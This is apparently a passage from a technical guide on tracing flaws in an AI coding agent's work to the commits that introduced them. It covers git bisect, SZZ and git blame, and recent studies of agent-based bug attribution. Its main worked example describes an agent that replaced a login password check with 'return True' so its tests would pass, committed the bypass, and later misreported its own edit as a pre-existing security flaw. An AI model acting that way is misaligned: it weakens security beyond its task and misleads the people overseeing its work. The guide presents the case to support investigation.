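
Halving is reliable only if the flaw appeared once and stayed. If the agent had opened the login in commit 3, closed it in commit 6 and opened it again in commit 10, the search would have ended at commit 10 and missed the first opening. With so few commits, the investigator can test all of them.

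An attack that works only some of the time can also lead the search to the wrong commit. Three of the four commits tested above had the flaw. If the attack succeeded on half of its attempts, a single attempt per commit would have had only a one-in-eight chance of detecting the flaw in all three. With ten attempts per commit, the chance is (1 − 1/1,024)³, or about 99.7%.

Commit 3 has the invented hash `7c1e4a2` and the message "Add tests for invoice pages". The investigator reads it, then undoes only its change to the login file:

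```
git bisect reset agent-work
git show 7c1e4a2 --stat                   # four files, one of them app/auth.py
git show 7c1e4a2 -- app/auth.py           # hash comparison replaced by return True
git show 7c1e4a2 -- app/auth.py | git apply -R
../run-notes/check-login.sh; echo $?      # 0: refused
```

The commit also changed three other files, so the last test is needed to confirm that only the edit to the login file lets the wrong password through.

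The commit's author field can be wrong, and the commit may include changes the user made in the meantime, so the investigator searches the transcript for `password_ok`. The search finds the edit at step 40 and the plan to undo it, neither of which is in the summary from step 120.

The investigator can now conclude that the agent bypassed the login check to run its page tests, committed the bypass along with the tests, lost the record of it when its context was compacted, and later reported its own edit as a security flaw. The team closes the security report and commits the restored check.

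### An old flaw that the agent exposed

Now suppose that the agent reports a different flaw: Anna can open `/invoices/17`, which belongs to another customer, Ben. A second script starts a clean copy of the service, logs in as Anna with her real password and requests a page:

```
../run-notes/get-as-anna.sh /invoices/17      # agent's code: Ben's invoice
git checkout agent-baseline
../run-notes/get-as-anna.sh /invoices/17      # 404: no such page
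```

It would be easy to read the 404 as "the flaw is absent". Halving would then end at commit 11, in which the agent added the page:

```diff
+@app.get("/invoices/<invoice_id>")
+def show_invoice(invoice_id):
+    return render(load_invoice(invoice_id))
```

But the new page calls `load_invoice`, which the agent didn't write. The investigator looks for other uses of that function in the baseline and finds an old print page:

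```
git grep -n load_invoice
#   app/print.py:31:    invoice = load_invoice(request.args["id"])
#   app/store.py:12:def load_invoice(invoice_id):
../run-notes/get-as-anna.sh "/print?id=17"    # baseline: Ben's invoice
```

`load_invoice` never checked who owns an invoice, so the flaw existed before the agent's change. The agent added a second page that calls the function and noticed the problem there. Unlike the open login, this flaw is in the version that customers use, so the company has to check whether anyone has read other people's invoices. Repairing `load_invoice` fixes the flaw on both pages.

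The answer would change if the print page had behaved differently:

| The print page in the baseline | Who introduced the flaw |
|---|---|
| Shows Ben's invoice | The earlier developers |
| Checks the owner before it calls `load_invoice` | The agent, which left out that check on its new page |
| Doesn't exist, and nothing else lets a user call `load_invoice` | Both contributed: the old function has no check, and the new page makes it reachable |

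*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for bug-tracing tools, uses a rule that fits the last row. It counts every commit that the failure depends on, including earlier ones that caused no failure by themselves.

### Why line history misleads

A quicker method is to run `git blame`, which prints the last commit that changed each line of a file. For the open login, it would show commit 3, provided that no later commit had changed the faulty line. For Ben's invoice, it would show that the new page came from commit 11, although the error is in the function the page calls.

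Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, turned this lookup into an automatic method, which researchers call SZZ after their initials. It starts from a repair and works backwards. In their example, a developer repairs bug 42233 by changing lines 20 and 40 of a file and deleting line 60:

1. SZZ takes the version just before the repair and looks up who last changed those three lines. The answers are revision 1.11 from February 2003, 1.14 from May and 1.16 from June.
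2. It compares these dates with the bug report, which a user filed on 3 April. Revisions 1.14 and 1.16 came later, so they can't have caused the reported failure.
3. That leaves revision 1.11, which had written `return i/0`, a division by zero.

SZZ treats the lines a developer repairs as the lines that caused the bug. This fails when the bug is a missing check. If the invoice agent had deleted a password check instead of replacing it, the repair would only add lines, and SZZ would have no old line to look up. Higo and colleagues built 279 small artificial histories and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. No configuration passed any of the 17 cases in which the bug was an omission or a deletion. In 14 of those cases, the repair only added code, and no tool returned any commit.

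Artificial histories can't show how common such cases are, but studies of real projects suggest they aren't rare. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of bug-introducing commits can't be reached with `git blame`. For instance, a developer may rename a function and forget to update a call to it in another file. The fix changes the call, so running `git blame` on that line doesn't lead to the commit that renamed the function.

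If the agent deleted a check, an investigator can search for the missing text instead. The command `git log -S matches_hash agent-baseline..agent-work -- app/auth.py` lists the agent's commits that changed how often `matches_hash` occurs in the login file, including any that removed it. The wrong-password test also works whether the agent replaced or deleted the check.

Patel and colleagues used SZZ to build Foresight-SWE, their benchmark of bugs that developers missed at first. Where the maintainers hadn't said which pull request caused a bug, SZZ proposed one. Because blame often points to the wrong change, a language model then judged each proposal and put it in one of four categories:

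| Category | What the earlier change did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authored | It introduced the faulty logic | A new line `if timeout:` ignores a timeout of 0 |
| Stale origin | It wrote code that was correct until a later change | A function suited all its callers until a later commit made it asynchronous |
| Carried | It moved or reformatted faulty code without changing what the code does | A function moves to another file with its old bug |
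| Unclear | The evidence doesn't show what it did | |

Only the "authored" category confirms the proposal. To choose "stale origin", the judge has to name the later commit that caused the problem or show that the faulty logic is older still. The judge's instructions suggest asking whether a careful reviewer would have called the code wrong when it was new. Suppose the developers wrote `load_invoice` when the service had a single customer, and a later commit opened the service to more customers. The missing owner check was harmless at first, so the later commit introduced the flaw.

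Patel and colleagues also ran each bug's tests on the code from just after the earlier pull request. A failing test shows that the bug was present by then, but the bug might predate that pull request, so attributing it to the pull request still depends on the maintainers' statements or the judge.

### Letting an agent search the history

Agents now trace bugs to the commits that introduced them better than older tools do. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) compared methods on Linux kernel bugs using the F1 score, which combines the share of named commits that are correct with the share of true causes found. A method from 2005 scored 0.54, the best method from 2025 scored 0.64, and the paper's agent scored 0.81.

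In their first version, the agent did a binary search through the candidate commits, reading the code at each midpoint instead of running a test. This could help when a flaw is hard to reproduce. A simpler version, in which the agent searched all the candidate commits for short pieces of text from the repair, scored higher and cost 43% less.

*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code only a repository and a bug fix, with no list of candidate commits, and had it find the commit that introduced the bug. In 79.7% of runs, Claude Code read the list of commits first and then opened the diffs that looked relevant. On 79 bugs in Java projects, it scored 0.771, higher than all ten SZZ methods in the comparison. The reference answers came from the developers' commit messages, and some were wrong or ambiguous. After Kondo and colleagues corrected these,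 the score rose to 0.938.

This strategy depends on informative commit messages. The message "Add tests for invoice pages" doesn't mention a change to the login, so an agent that chooses diffs by their messages could skip the one that introduced the flaw. These methods also start from a known fix, whereas an investigator with a test that detects the flaw can run a binary search through the commits before a fix exists.

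### Checking whether the cause is older than the baseline

If the investigator already suspects a particular commit, Git can show whether it belongs to the history of the baseline:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor 7c1e4a2 agent-baseline \
  && echo ANCESTOR || echo NOT-ANCESTOR       # NOT-ANCESTOR
```

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) required this check to build a benchmark of old bugs. It took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It then had to confirm that each bug was already in the January version, because a later change might have introduced it.

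An agent had to identify the commit that made the failure possible, run the ancestry command and report both the command and its answer. If the commit was an ancestor, the agent could no longer reject the bug as too recent. It could reject a bug on only four grounds:

- The condition that triggers the failure arrived after January.
- The January version rejected the input on purpose.
- The repair added a feature or a supported platform that the project had never promised.
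- The faulty code wasn't in the January version.

The agent had to support any rejection with evidence from the code or the history, and it could run the January version to see what happened. It could use a commit message to choose where to look, but not to decide the matter. It also saw the result of an improved form of SZZ, which Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2006) had developed in *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes*, but only as a hint.

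Paina and colleagues started with 4,763 bugs that maintainers had fixed. They excluded 1,418 because they could no longer match the code to the January version. The agent's check removed another 844, and removing duplicates left 2,457.

Some of these are still doubtful. Paina and colleagues checked a sample of 100 by hand and rejected 12, for reasons that included bad timing and wrong locations. The procedure is also biased towards old origins, because the agent must keep any bug it can't disprove. That rule makes sense for a benchmark, but an investigator who followed it would blame the earlier developers whenever there wasn't enough evidence. A third verdict, "origin unknown", is fairer in those cases.

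Paina and colleagues then had ten models search the January versions for bugs. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and at most 8.1% of any run's findings matched one of them. Yet a panel of models judged about 85% of a sample of findings to be real. The agents mostly found different bugs:

| Type of bug | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
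| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 7.7% | 18.0% |

A lack of earlier reports of a flaw is weak evidence that the agent created it. The panel had to demonstrate each bug on the January code, so a flaw that existed only in an agent's edited copy should have failed that check. But validity varied between models, and it was only 64% to 73% for three of the nine models in this test.

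### When agents copy code from one another

If several agents work on related programs, the agent that reports a flaw may have copied it from another. Its history then shows when the faulty code arrived, but not which agent wrote it. In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Yu and Cui (2026) look for the agent and version that first introduced such a flaw, without any record of which agent copied from which.

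Their method needs every agent's saved versions with timestamps, a test that shows the unsafe behaviour, and the name of the function responsible:

1. It goes back to the first version of the reporting agent's program that fails the test.
2. It picks the three other agents whose versions of the function look most similar. From each, it takes the most similar version and the first unsafe one.
3. It puts each candidate function into the reporting agent's program and runs 23 other inputs as well as the test.
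4. It accepts a candidate only if the program behaves exactly as before on all of them. Among several equally good matches, it prefers the earliest.
5. It repeats the search from the matching agent, in case that agent had copied the code too. If nothing matches in the first round, it concludes that the flaw arose in the reporting agent.

Yu and Cui write the condition in the fourth step as *φ*(*α*[*r* ← *v*]) = *φ*(*α*). Here *α* is the reporting agent's program, *r* is the function, *v* is the candidate version that replaces it, and *φ* is the list of results. The additional inputs help distinguish copying from coincidence, because two agents can make the same mistake independently. In 100 comparisons with unrelated code that was unsafe in the same way, the other results differed every time.

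The method named the right agent and version, or correctly found no outside source, for 96.8% of 158 test questions. Comparing every saved version without repeating the search was correct for 77.2%, and it failed mostly because it stopped at an agent that had only passed the code on. Choosing the agent with the most similar text was correct for 20.9%.

The histories were small and controlled, with three to seven agents and one planted fault in each line of descent. The fault let a certain kind of request skip confirmation. In a further test with other faults, the method solved 9 of 11 cases. In both errors, an intermediate agent had revised the code until it behaved like an unrelated agent's faulty version.

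Missing records are a more serious problem. When Yu and Cui deleted the true source's saved versions in 135 cases, the method identified another agent as the source in 128 and reported no outside source in the other seven. Matching behaviour can't prove that one agent copied from another, so a team should have its harness record the source and version whenever an agent copies code.

When a fault was copied from elsewhere, the team also has to decide which commit to look for. Higo and colleagues distinguish the commit where the fault was first written from the commit that brought it into the program under repair. If the invoice agent had copied an open login from another agent's experiment, the team would look at the experiment's commit to learn why the mistake was made, and at the invoice agent's commit to learn how it got into the product.

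### Cases that the history cannot settle

`git bisect` can search only committed versions. If the agent makes a single commit at the end of its job, the search can show only that the flaw appeared after the baseline. But many harnesses save each edit, so the investigator can apply the edits one by one to a copy of the baseline and run the test after each. This misses changes the agent made with shell commands, unless the investigator replays those too.

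| Situation | Why the search fails | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left edits uncommitted | A fresh clone doesn't contain them | `git diff HEAD` in the agent's folder |
| Someone squashed the commits | One large commit contains all the edits | The original branch, or `git reflog` in the agent's folder |
| Someone rebased the branch | The commits have new hashes that don't match the transcript | Comparing the diffs instead of the hashes |
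| The agent changed the database or a setting | Every clean copy passes the test | The commands in the transcript |
| An outside service changed | Old versions run against today's service | Saved responses, or the provider's list of changes |

Git's reflog, a local record of where a branch has pointed, helps only temporarily because Git eventually deletes commits that no branch uses. The team should therefore keep the agent's original branch until it has dealt with the findings.

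A change in an outside service can make a new flaw look old. Suppose the invoice service passes logins to another company, which starts accepting expired passwords while the agent is working. The test now fails on both the agent's code and the baseline, although the baseline was safe when the job began. Paina and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding projects that depend on outside services and installing package versions from the date of the snapshot. A company can't exclude its own login provider, and without saved responses from before the job, it may never learn when the flaw began. In that case, the report should give the origin as unknown.
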